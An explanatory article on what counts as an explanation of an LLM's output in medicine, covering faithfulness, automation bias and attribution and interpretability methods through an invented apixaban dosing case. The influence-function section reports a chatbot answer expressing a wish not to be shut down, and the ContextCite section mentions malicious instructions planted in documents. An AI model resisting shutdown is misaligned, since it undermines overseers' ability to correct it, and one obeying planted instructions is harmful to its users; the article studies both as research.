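# What counts as a meaningful explanation of a generative model's output for clinicians, patients and other expert users

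## What does it mean to explain an answer from a generative model?

A generative model is an AI system that produces new text or images piece by piece instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. The most familiar kind is the large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Doctors use LLMs to draft notes and to check a diagnosis or a dose, and patients ask them about symptoms and medicines. The answers are fluent and usually include reasons. Researchers in explainable AI study how people can understand what such systems produce. The field is older than LLMs, and researchers developed many of its methods for programs that output a single number or label.

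A user who asks for an explanation of a model's answer may want to know what caused the answer, or may want grounds for believing it. An explanation that serves one purpose well can be useless for the other.

### One score or many tokens

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, often with an element of chance, adds it to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text. Predicting a word from its context is the common theme of language models from the 1980s to the present, as Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, recount. In symbols, the probability that a prompt x leads to an answer made of the tokens w₁ to wₙ is a product:

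P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The model predicts each token from everything before it, including the words it has just produced. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 predictions, and it would be hard to point to one of them as the decision. Chance complicates this further. *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2025) points out that the same input can give a different output on a second run.

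A classifier's output is easier to explain than generated text. *From principles to practice* (Liu, Chen and Ko, 2026) describes a predictive model at Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan that estimates, every 15 minutes, the risk that a dialysis patient's systolic blood pressure will fall below 90 mmHg within the next hour. Because the output is one number about one defined event, attribution methods can calculate how far each input pushed it up or down. The hospital also runs a generative service that supports doctors on dialysis rounds, but its output has no such number to analyse. For generated text, Liu and colleagues think explanation often works better as traceability, meaning a link from each statement to a source that a clinician can check. This is sensible advice for a hospital, but a source gives the reader grounds for accepting a statement without explaining why the model produced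 it.

### Why this dose?

An invented case illustrates the difference. An 84-year-old patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The patient weighs 55 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.7 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. The doctor asks an LLM with access to the record for the right dose of apixaban, a drug that prevents clots. The model recommends the reduced dose, 2.5 mg twice daily.

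The official US label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for apixaban in its April 2025 revision, settles whether that is right. (The FDA is the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator.) For most patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, meaning atrial fibrillation without certain serious valve problems, the recommended dose is 5 mg twice daily. It drops to 2.5 mg twice daily for patients with at least two of these three characteristics:

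- age 80 or over
- body weight 60 kg or less
- serum creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more

The invented patient has all three, so the model's answer is correct.

Even this simple check has conditions. The rule applies only to atrial fibrillation. For a clot in a deep vein, the label has a different schedule that starts at 10 mg twice daily. A patient already on 2.5 mg should avoid ketoconazole, ritonavir and similar drugs, which raise the level of apixaban in the blood. The patient in this case is American, and the rule would be different in Australia. The Australian label, MedsInfo's *Eliquis PI* (Eliquis is the brand name), has the same two-of-three rule but excludes patients whose kidney function is below 25 mL/min. By the common Cockcroft–Gault formula, this patient's kidney function would be just over 25 mL/min if male and about 21 if female, so an Australian doctor could prescribe the drug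 only if the patient were male.

Suppose the doctor now asks, "Why this dose?" The question has at least five readings.

| What the doctor may mean | What would answer it here |
|---|---|
| What evidence supports the dose? | The two-of-three rule on the label, and the clinical trials behind the drug |
| Which facts in the record did the model use? | Age, weight and creatinine, with the date of each entry |
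| What in the model produced the answer? | An account of the training and computation that made "2.5" a likelier continuation than "5" |
| How likely is the answer to be wrong? | The model's error rate on similar dosing questions, or a stated confidence that matches it |
| What would change the answer? | Different values for at least two of the three facts, such as a weight of 65 kg and a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL |

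Changing any one of the three facts (age, weight or creatinine) would not change the dose, although each is a good reason for it. If the scales were faulty and the patient really weighs 65 kg, the dose stays the same because age and creatinine are enough. If creatinine recovers after treatment, age and weight are enough.

People in different roles tend to ask different questions. A developer who wants to repair a fault needs to know what in the model produced the output. A clinician about to sign the prescription cares more about the evidence, the facts used and the chance of error. The patient may wonder what would change the dose, or whether half of what a neighbour takes is enough. A regulator is likely to ask how often such answers are wrong and whether anyone can reconstruct one afterwards, which is a separate matter from what the law means by an explanation. Mesinovic and colleagues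 warn that an explanation that satisfies a machine-learning expert may be of no practical use to a nurse or a regulator. Moser and Sariyar make a similar point with a diabetes chatbot in *Explainable Versus Interpretable AI in Healthcare*. A worried patient may benefit from hearing that fibre is a speed bump for sugar, while a physician wants a detailed analysis of the evidence. Both papers reason from examples, so this division of questions is only a rough guide.

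### Causes and justifications

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), an influential review of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, distinguishes causal explanations from justifications. The doctor's question mixes the two. A causal explanation gives information about what caused an event, while a justification gives the reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how a person or system reached it.

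A careful pharmacist's justification for a dose is usually also the reason they chose it. They look up the rule, compare it with the record and write 2.5 mg because the rule requires it. With an LLM, the cause of the answer may differ from its justification. The model may have applied the rule, or its training text may have contained so many very old patients on the reduced dose that the age "84" alone made "2.5" likely. The label justifies the answer equally well in both cases.

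The difference shows up with another patient who is also 84 but weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL. Only one criterion holds, so the correct dose is 5 mg. A model that applies the rule gets this right, while a model that goes by age alone would halve the dose and leave the patient with too little protection against a stroke. A justification supports the current answer, whereas a correct causal explanation also gives some idea of how the model will behave on the next patient. The justification may be enough for a doctor when anyone can look up the dose in a minute.

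Knowing how LLMs work in general does not supply the causal explanation of a particular answer. Moser and Sariyar observe that one can accurately describe how a network learns and how it calculates a probability for each possible output without knowing which features of the input decided the result. A description of token-by-token generation applies to every answer an LLM gives, right or wrong, so it does not explain why the model gave one answer rather than another.

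### Faithful and plausible

The doctor could ask the model for its reasons. Suppose it replies that the patient is over 80, weighs less than 60 kg and has a raised creatinine. These reasons fully justify the answer, but the doctor can't tell from the reply whether they caused the model to give it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness in such cases. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

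Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it. They also conclude that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot test its faithfulness. People who need the explanation do not already know how the model works, so they can only report whether it convinces them.

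Better decisions do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted commas, and their results would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model worked. The example is far-fetched, but it establishes that usefulness and faithfulness need separate tests. (For an LLM's written reasoning, its chain of thought, researchers have devised such tests.)

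Perfect faithfulness is probably unrealistic. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the model's computation, so a determined critic will find inputs where the explanation and the computation diverge. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is on different tasks and inputs, and to stop treating a single counterexample as a refutation.

### What people expect from an explanation

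Plausibility has its own research literature, and much of Miller's review concerns it. One of the main findings is that people explain by contrast. They usually want to know why P happened rather than some Q they had expected, which Miller calls the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

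The doctor's question has several possible unstated foils of this sort. The answer to "Why 2.5 mg rather than 5 mg?" depends on the patient's age, weight and creatinine. Those three facts hardly help with "Why apixaban rather than warfarin?", which requires comparing apixaban with an older anticoagulant. "Why any anticoagulant at all?" requires weighing the risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding. If the doctor asks only "why", the model has to infer which question is meant, and it can give a long, accurate answer to the wrong one.

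Contrastive explanations are easy to confuse with counterfactual ones, and *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tries to distinguish them. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change in the input that would have led to a different output, while a contrastive explanation sets out the difference between two outcomes. The distinction blurs when there are only two options, but the two kinds still differ somewhat in the choice between 2.5 mg and 5 mg, where a contrastive explanation can cite all three facts and a counterfactual one has to change two of them together.

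Miller also reports that people almost never expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes out of very many, and cognitive biases influence the choice. This makes explanations short enough to use, but it also leaves room for persuasion. Miller acknowledges that an explainer who wants to win trust may do better with a convincing explanation than with the true one. Because Miller's evidence is about what people give and accept as explanations, it can guide the design of explanations that readers will take in, but it can't ensure that those explanations are true.

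### Following advice, and when not to

An explanation should help the doctor accept good advice and reject bad advice. The best-known failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinical software, according to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion*. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms, errors of commission and errors of omission. A doctor who halves the dose for the 72 kg patient on the model's advice, with the weight and creatinine in plain view, makes an error of commission. It is an error of omission if the doctor overlooks a ritonavir prescription because the model's answer did not mention it.

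The effect can be large. *Augmentation or erosion* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience only partly protected them from wrong suggestions. The researchers had staged the suggestions, so these numbers do not carry over to a clinic.

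Training may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, so making a model more accurate also makes clinicians less able to catch the errors that remain.

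Distrusting everything would be no better, because people would also reject good advice. The goal is what researchers call appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Reliance is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude, and they don't always match. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study with mostly nurses, participants trusted the incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

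To measure reliance, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have each person answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. Two rates follow:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

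Measuring the effect of a model's advice requires recording each doctor's answer before they see it. Suppose 20 doctors all prescribe 2.5 mg for the 84-year-old after the model recommends it. If 15 of them had already written 2.5 mg, their agreement with the model doesn't show that the advice affected them, and only the other five reveal anything about its effect.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure on about 200 people who had to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Without explanations, participants corrected 29.6% of their wrong first answers when the program's advice was right, and kept 71.9% of their right ones when it was wrong. When the program highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, the first rate rose to 38.9%, a result at the edge of statistical significance, while the second changed little, to 69.5%. Counting only how often people followed the advice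 would not have separated these two rates.

Few of the people in such experiments are professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that 20 used lay people or crowd workers. Ten reported the first rate and nine the second.

The two rates also miss errors that the person and the program share. Schemmer and colleagues exclude every case in which both start from the same answer, which is reasonable because nobody can then tell whether the person relied on the program or on their own judgment. But a doctor who thinks that being 84 is reason enough for the reduced dose, using a model that makes the same mistake, would confidently underdose the 72 kg patient, and neither rate would count the error.

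## Why can developers not say what produced a particular answer?

The company that built the model can look at every number behind the apixaban answer and still not know whether the model applied the dosing rule or reacted to the patient's age. Some obstacles lie inside the model, while others come from the software around it or the terms on which a hospital uses it.

### Billions of numbers without labels

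An LLM's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Nobody writes a rule about apixaban into them. A model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, carries out roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions for each token, so an answer of 300 tokens takes about 5 trillion. The developer could record every operation, but no parameter is labelled "age over 80", and the same parameters help to produce answers about football and tax law.

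The computation also mixes the facts together early on. Nearly all LLMs use a step called attention, in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones and blends in information from those that score highest. As this repeats in layer after layer, the numbers at the position of "creatinine" come to carry information about the age and the weight too, so nobody can follow one fact through the calculation as they could in a spreadsheet.

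Developers also can't identify what produced an answer just by observing the model's behaviour. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that any particular output could have come from many different processes, from memorisation to creative problem solving.

Better records would only partly help developers explain what produced an answer. In *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, Herrera (2025) uses Boge's distinction between opacity of training and opacity of representation. The first comes from how developers select and process data and tune the model, and they can often reduce it. The second comes from how a network stores what it has learned, and Boge considers it irreducible. That may be too pessimistic, since researchers can now trace some features inside a model, but documentation will not remove this kind of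 opacity.

### Identical requests, different doses

Suppose that for the 84-year-old who weighs 55 kg, the model gives the correct, reduced dose of 2.5 mg a probability of 0.7 and the full dose of 5 mg a probability of 0.3. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If ten doctors send the same request, on average seven receive the correct dose and three receive the full dose. The chance that two identical requests get different advice is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

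A particular doctor got 5 mg because the model gave the full dose a probability of 0.3 and a random number happened to select it. The record doesn't explain the result, because the other doctors sent the same one. The developer can explain the random number completely, but it has nothing to do with medicine. The probability is the part that matters, and it came out of the model's billions of parameters. The random draw also shapes the rest of the answer, because the model continues from whichever dose was selected. A doctor who receives 5 mg will probably receive reasons for 5 mg as well.

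Developers can reduce the variation by lowering a setting called temperature, which makes the most likely token even more likely to be drawn. At a temperature of 0.2, the 0.7 in this example becomes about 0.986. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so all ten doctors get 2.5 mg, with no sign that the model came fairly close to recommending twice as much.

### Too much text to trace

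The 0.7 and 0.3 ultimately come from the training data. For most commercial models that data is secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens for one of these models. A person looking at one document per second would need about 100 years to see them all.

Even a complete search of the training data might not find a single passage responsible for an answer. When Grosse and colleagues estimated which training passages had influenced a model's outputs, they found the influence spread over many passages rather than concentrated in a few. The model's answer about apixaban may have been influenced slightly by each of many sources, including the drug label, thousands of case reports and pages about old age that never mention the drug.

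### The software around the model

A doctor's question is usually only part of what the model receives. The vendor may add instructions that the doctor never sees, such as "prefer the lower dose in frail patients", and a search may add passages from a guideline. The model may also call other programs, for example to read the creatinine from the record or to calculate kidney function. If the record system returns a creatinine result from last spring, the model can reason correctly and still give the wrong dose, and studying its parameters would not reveal the fault.

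A vendor can also replace the model behind the same product name. If nobody tells the hospital, a doctor who repeats last month's question may unknowingly be asking a different model. Mesinovic and colleagues expect this drift between versions to make regulation harder. It also makes the advice harder to explain afterwards, because an investigator who can no longer run the version that gave it can only test its successor.

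Most of these problems are worse for a hospital than for the developer. A hospital that uses a commercial model usually sends text to the vendor's servers and gets text back, perhaps with some token probabilities. It doesn't have the model's parameters (commonly called weights), so it can't use any method that needs them.

With good logs, a developer can still state a fair amount about a single answer:

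| Record | What the developer can state | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which model answered, and when | Why this version favours 2.5 mg |
| Full prompt | Every word the model received, including hidden instructions and the creatinine value | Which of those words affected the dose |
| Retrieved documents | That the passage from the drug label was in front of the model | Whether the model used it |
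| Token probabilities | That "2.5" had 0.7 and "5" had 0.3 | Where those numbers came from, and how often such an answer is right |

These records would be enough to find the outdated creatinine. They wouldn't reveal whether the model had halved the dose because of age alone.

### Removing one fact at a time

Attribution methods are meant to fill in some of the last column by assigning shares of responsibility for an output to parts of the input, to the training data or to components of the model.

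For the input, the simplest method is to remove one part, run the model again and see what changes. If h(X) is a number that describes the output when the model sees all the facts X, the score of fact i is

h(X) − h(X without i)

In the apixaban case, let the number be 1 if the model recommends 2.5 mg and 0 if it recommends 5 mg. Suppose the model applies the label's rule exactly and treats a missing fact as an unmet criterion. With age, weight and creatinine all present, the output is 1. If the weight is removed, the output is still 1 because age and creatinine are enough, so the weight scores 1 − 1 = 0. Age and creatinine each score zero for the same reason, although the three facts together fully determine the dose.

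Testing a fact's influence by deleting it from the input fails when several facts support the same conclusion, as they often do in a medical record. Kidney disease may appear in the diagnosis list, the laboratory results and the last discharge letter, and deleting any one of these might not change the answer.

It is also unclear what removing a fact should mean. Some methods delete the words, while others replace them with a neutral marker. A record with no weight differs from one with a higher weight, and a well-designed model might output a request for the missing weight. The score then partly reflects how the model handles missing information.

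### Shapley values

A better-known method removes facts in every possible combination. It uses the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings fairly among the players. Here the players are the facts and the winnings are the output:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of facts that leaves out fact i. There are n facts, |S| of them are in the set, and v(S) is the model's output given only the facts in S. The first bracket weights each term so that the sum is an average over all the orders in which the facts could be added. The second bracket measures how much the output changes when fact i is added to S.

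For the patient's age, the calculation has four lines:

| Facts already present | Factor | Output without age | Output with age | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Creatinine | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Weight and creatinine | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The contributions add up to one third, and the same calculation gives weight and creatinine one third each. This is because whichever fact is added second changes the dose, and each fact is second in a third of the possible orders.

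If a model used only age, age would instead score 1 and the other two facts 0, both with Shapley values and with single removal. Attribution can therefore expose this particular shortcut, which neither the correct answer nor a good justification would reveal.

Shapley values come with three guarantees. The scores add up to the difference between the output with all the facts and the output with none, facts that contribute equally get equal scores, and a fact that never changes the output gets zero. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines whether these guarantees hold when the model's answers are random. The first fails if the software runs the model afresh each time it needs an output. The full calculation uses the output for a given set of facts once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and outputs from two separate runs may differ and no longer cancel. With the probabilities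 of 0.7 and 0.3 from above, they would differ 42% of the time.

One remedy is to run each combination once, store the answer and reuse it. This restores the guarantees, but Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that it may make the model look less random than it is in use. Averaging several runs makes the scores more stable, but they still don't add up exactly.

The other difficulty is the amount of computation required. Three facts have 8 combinations, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million, so researchers test only a sample. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) examined how 100 adjectives in a prompt affect a model's answers. Even with only 200 sampled combinations per question, it needed 57,000 model calls for 285 questions. The whole project, with five models and two follow-up studies, took about 1.4 million calls. That much computation may be acceptable for a one-off study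 of a model, but hardly when a doctor is waiting for an answer.

Naudot and colleagues also used a medical example to test variants that need less computation. They gave a commercial model, GPT-4.1 mini, lists of symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. Then they removed symptoms in different combinations and measured how much the wording of each answer differed from the original. The method needs only the text of the answers, so a hospital could use it without access to the model's weights. Removing one symptom at a time gave scores that agreed with the full Shapley calculation less consistently than scores from stored answers did, but the computation it required grew only in proportion to the number of symptoms.

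This comparison measures agreement with Shapley values, which doesn't show whether the scores capture what the model was doing. In a dosing task, the measure of drift could also miss a difference in dose, because it compares the general meaning of two answers, and sentences that recommend 2.5 mg and 5 mg share almost every word.

### Integrated gradients

With access to the model's weights, developers can compute gradients instead of removing words. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one input number changed very slightly. A single gradient can mislead because the output may have levelled off at the actual input. At 55 kg, for example, a slightly different body weight would not change the dose.

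Integrated gradients deals with this by moving from a neutral reference input to the real one in small steps. At each step, it calculates the gradient for every input number. It then averages each number's gradients along the path and multiplies the average by the total change in that number. The resulting scores add up to the difference in output between the reference and the real input.

The scores depend on the choice of reference, and text has no obvious neutral one. The steps between the reference and the input also don't correspond to real text, because a language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and the point halfway between the lists for "84" and a blank matches no word.

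### From a single score to a written answer

All these methods need a single number to explain, but an LLM produces a paragraph. The usual solution is to keep the answer fixed and calculate how likely the model would have been to write it if parts of the input had been missing.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this for documents that a model has been given to work with. Their method takes four steps:

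1. Choose a statement in the model's answer, and split the documents into sentences.
2. Leave out a random selection of the sentences, and calculate the probability that the model would still write the same statement.
3. Repeat this with other random selections, 32 times in the basic version.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the probability from the sentences present. Each sentence gets a weight in the formula, and that weight is its score.

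The formula is a plain sum, with the probability p converted to log(p / (1 − p)) so that the value has no upper or lower limit. The fitting procedure also pushes most weights to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. That is why, in one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

Because the method removes sentences in random combinations, it can detect effects that removing one sentence at a time misses. For the apixaban rule, with the dose coded as 1 or 0 as before, the best-fitting sum over all eight combinations gives age, weight and creatinine a score of one half each. This sum is still an approximation, because it predicts that removing one fact will lower the output by one half, when the output doesn't change until a second fact is removed.

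In tests on two small models, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat the alternatives at finding the sentences whose removal made a statement less likely. When the researchers planted malicious instructions in a document, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the strongest influence on the answer in more than 95% of cases. It needs the probability the model assigns to a given statement, so a hospital that receives only text can't run it.

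ContextCite looks for the sentences that caused the model to make a statement, which may differ from those that support it. Suppose the model misreads the label's dosing schedule for deep vein clots and recommends 10 mg for atrial fibrillation. No sentence on the label supports that dose, but ContextCite should still point to the misread schedule, and a doctor who looked there would see the mistake.

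Later methods need less computation. Reading off the attention weights, the numbers that govern how much information the model takes from each earlier token, would need even less, since the model computes them anyway. But a simple average of these weights is unreliable, and in the ContextCite tests it did fairly well on one model and poorly on the other. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) therefore ran removal tests once on a set of training examples to learn which of the model's many attention components are reliable. After that, the attention weights alone gave scores about as good as those from repeated removal, with a fraction of the computation.

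*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) needs only two runs of the model, one with the original words and one with those words masked, and then one pass backwards through the computation. The backward pass divides the difference in the answer's log probability between the two runs among the masked words. Words that made the answer less likely get negative scores. On a model with 8 billion parameters, processing 16 examples took about 11 seconds in total and used just under 19 GB of memory.

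The method's accuracy depended heavily on the task. Liang and colleagues hid relevant sentences among irrelevant ones and checked how much of the hidden material appeared in the top-ranked 10% of words. The method found 67% of it when the question asked for two items but only 14% when it asked for eight, although that was the best result among the seven methods they compared. On 48 questions that required combining facts, with the cutoff raised to 30% of the text, it found all the supporting sentences in 85% of cases, and in 96% with a newer model of 9 billion parameters.

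These percentages measure how well the scores match the evidence that people marked as relevant. A model may reach the right answer in another way, so a faithful method could score lower. Liang and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem, in which they masked the top-ranked words step by step and measured how quickly the answer became unlikely. DeltaTrace did best on 10 of 13 tasks with the 8-billion-parameter model.

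### Tracing an answer to the training data

To find out whether a training document caused an answer, one could delete it, train the model again and compare the two models. For 3.2 billion documents this would take 3.2 billion training runs. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining:

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training text and q is the question with the model's answer. L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss on z, and ∇L(q) does the same for the answer. H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the loss as parameters change together. Its inverse is used to estimate how the parameters would shift if z were removed from training. A high score means that without z, the model would have been less likely to give the answer.

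The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. With 8 billion parameters, it has about 64 quintillion entries, so any practical method has to approximate it. Before 2023, researchers had managed this only for models of up to 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, did it for models of up to 52 billion.

The results suggested that larger models learn more abstractly. When a chatbot's answer expressed a wish not to be shut down, the most influential passages for a model of 810 million parameters only shared phrases with it, such as "continue existing". For the largest model, they included a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer faces separation from its crew. A surprising weakness of the estimates was that a passage's influence fell almost to zero if its key phrases came in the opposite order.

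The formula assumes that training continues until the loss can fall no further, but developers normally stop well before that. Grosse and colleagues accept that the scores poorly predict what full retraining would do, and interpret them instead as estimates of a smaller adjustment close to the finished model. They searched only a fraction of the training data, and they studied models before the later training that turns them into assistants.

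Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions directly. They trained small models twice, once on all the text and once without the sentences relevant to a particular fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. If only the first model could state the fact correctly, the removed sentences must have mattered, and a good method should rank them among the most influential.

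For some grammatical patterns, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed set. For facts, the highest share was 35%, and 26% for models trained on Wikipedia. Most of the highly ranked Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, for example Paris without France. The models were tiny by today's standards, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier study that found similar trouble in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. In that study, documents that supported a fact reached the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

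The same experiment also suggests that an answer may not have a single source. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts that its training text covered well. After the researchers removed the relevant sentences and retrained it, it still got roughly 400 of them right. Their filters may have missed some sentences, and the model may have guessed other facts or inferred them from related ones. Where it guessed or inferred a fact, no small set of documents was necessary for the answer.

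These checks take a lot of computing time. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 hours of graphics-processor time, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a related study of grammar, needed about 5,700 hours to verify its attributions by retraining. Different methods can also give conflicting results, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises the possibility that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim about the data.

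Text matching is much faster and solves a simpler problem. OLMoTrace looks for passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the model's training data. It uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow, so it can look up a passage much as a person looks up a name in a telephone directory. The system keeps the longest and most unusual matches and displays the documents that contain them. For an average answer of 458 tokens, the search takes about 4.5 seconds.

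A match proves that the model's training data contained those words. This is useful for spotting copied text or finding the web page where a claim appears. Liu and colleagues, who built OLMoTrace, warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The words "2.5 mg twice daily" would match copies of the apixaban label even if the model had used only the patient's age to choose the dose, or if the dose were wrong for this patient.

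OLMoTrace also misses anything the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, and for passages of more than 15 tokens OLMoTrace performed far worse than a method designed to handle such changes.

### A ranking is not a rule

Suppose input attribution gives the doctor an ideal result, in which "84", "55 kg" and "1.7 mg/dL" each score one third and every other word scores zero. This is reassuring, since these are the right facts. But at least three different rules would produce the same scores, so the doctor could not tell from them which rule the model follows.

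| Rule the model might follow | Single-removal score of each fact | Shapley value of each fact | Dose for the 84-year-old with 72 kg and 1.1 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce if any one criterion holds | 0 | 1/3 | 2.5 mg (wrong) |
| Reduce if any two hold | 0 | 1/3 | 5 mg (right) |
| Reduce only if all three hold | 1 | 1/3 | 5 mg (right) |

A model with the first rule would underdose the heavier patient. A model with the third would dose that patient correctly but give the full dose to an 84-year-old who weighs 55 kg and has normal creatinine, when the label calls for the reduced dose. To tell the rules apart, the developer would need the output for each combination, but the Shapley value averages these outputs into a single number.

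The scores also leave out the thresholds. A highlight on "55 kg" does not show the doctor that the limit is 60 kg, or whether the model has the correct limit. The statement "the label requires two of three criteria, and this patient meets all three" includes both the rule and the facts, so the doctor can check the rule against the label and the facts against the patient's record.

A high score also doesn't mean that a fact should have influenced the answer. If the name of the ward scored highest, the method might have correctly identified what caused the recommendation, and the doctor would have good reason to ignore that recommendation. Recognising this requires medical knowledge that the ranking doesn't provide.

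## What can be learned by looking inside the model?

Attribution scores can show that a model used the right facts, but not which dosing rule it applied to them. Developers who have the model's weights can examine the steps between input and output. The study of these steps is called mechanistic interpretability. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces individual answers, including one in a medical case, through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

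### Concepts as directions

While an LLM processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number usually responds to many unrelated things rather than to one concept, such as "pregnant" or "high blood pressure". This is probably because the model represents more concepts than it has numbers, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

Researchers therefore look for patterns across the whole list. A list of numbers is a point in space, and a pattern is a direction in that space, which researchers call a feature. Suppose there were only two numbers per token, with these three features:

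- pregnancy: (1, 0)
- high blood pressure: (0, 1)
- kidney disease: (0.6, 0.8)

The activations (3, 4) could then mean either pregnancy at strength 3 plus high blood pressure at strength 4, or kidney disease alone at strength 5. Researchers prefer the interpretation with fewer concepts because they assume that only a few matter for any one token.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions from millions of examples. It converts the activations x into feature strengths a, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

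a = ReLU(W₁x + b), x̂ = W₂a

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to keep both the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² and a penalty on active features small. The columns of W₂ are the feature directions.

An autoencoder finds the concepts present at one point in the model. A transcoder has a similar design but predicts a processing step's output from its input, so it can stand in for that step. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. About 235 of these features are active on an average token.

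A transcoder's features come without labels, so researchers label each one by reading the passages on which it is most active, and they can get this wrong. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for arithmetic features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found numerous mistakes, but no such complete check is possible for medical concepts.

### From features to a graph

An attribution graph links the features that led to one output token. Building it takes five steps:

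1. Run the model on the prompt and record which features are active.
2. Add a correction, called an error node, wherever the transcoder's output differs from the model's. Keep the attention pattern as it was. The substitute now gives exactly the same output for this prompt.
3. Calculate each feature's contribution to every later feature and to the output. The contribution is the strength of the first feature times the weight of the connection, and the contributions to a feature simply add up.
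4. Remove weak features. This typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
5. Group related features by hand and draw the diagram.

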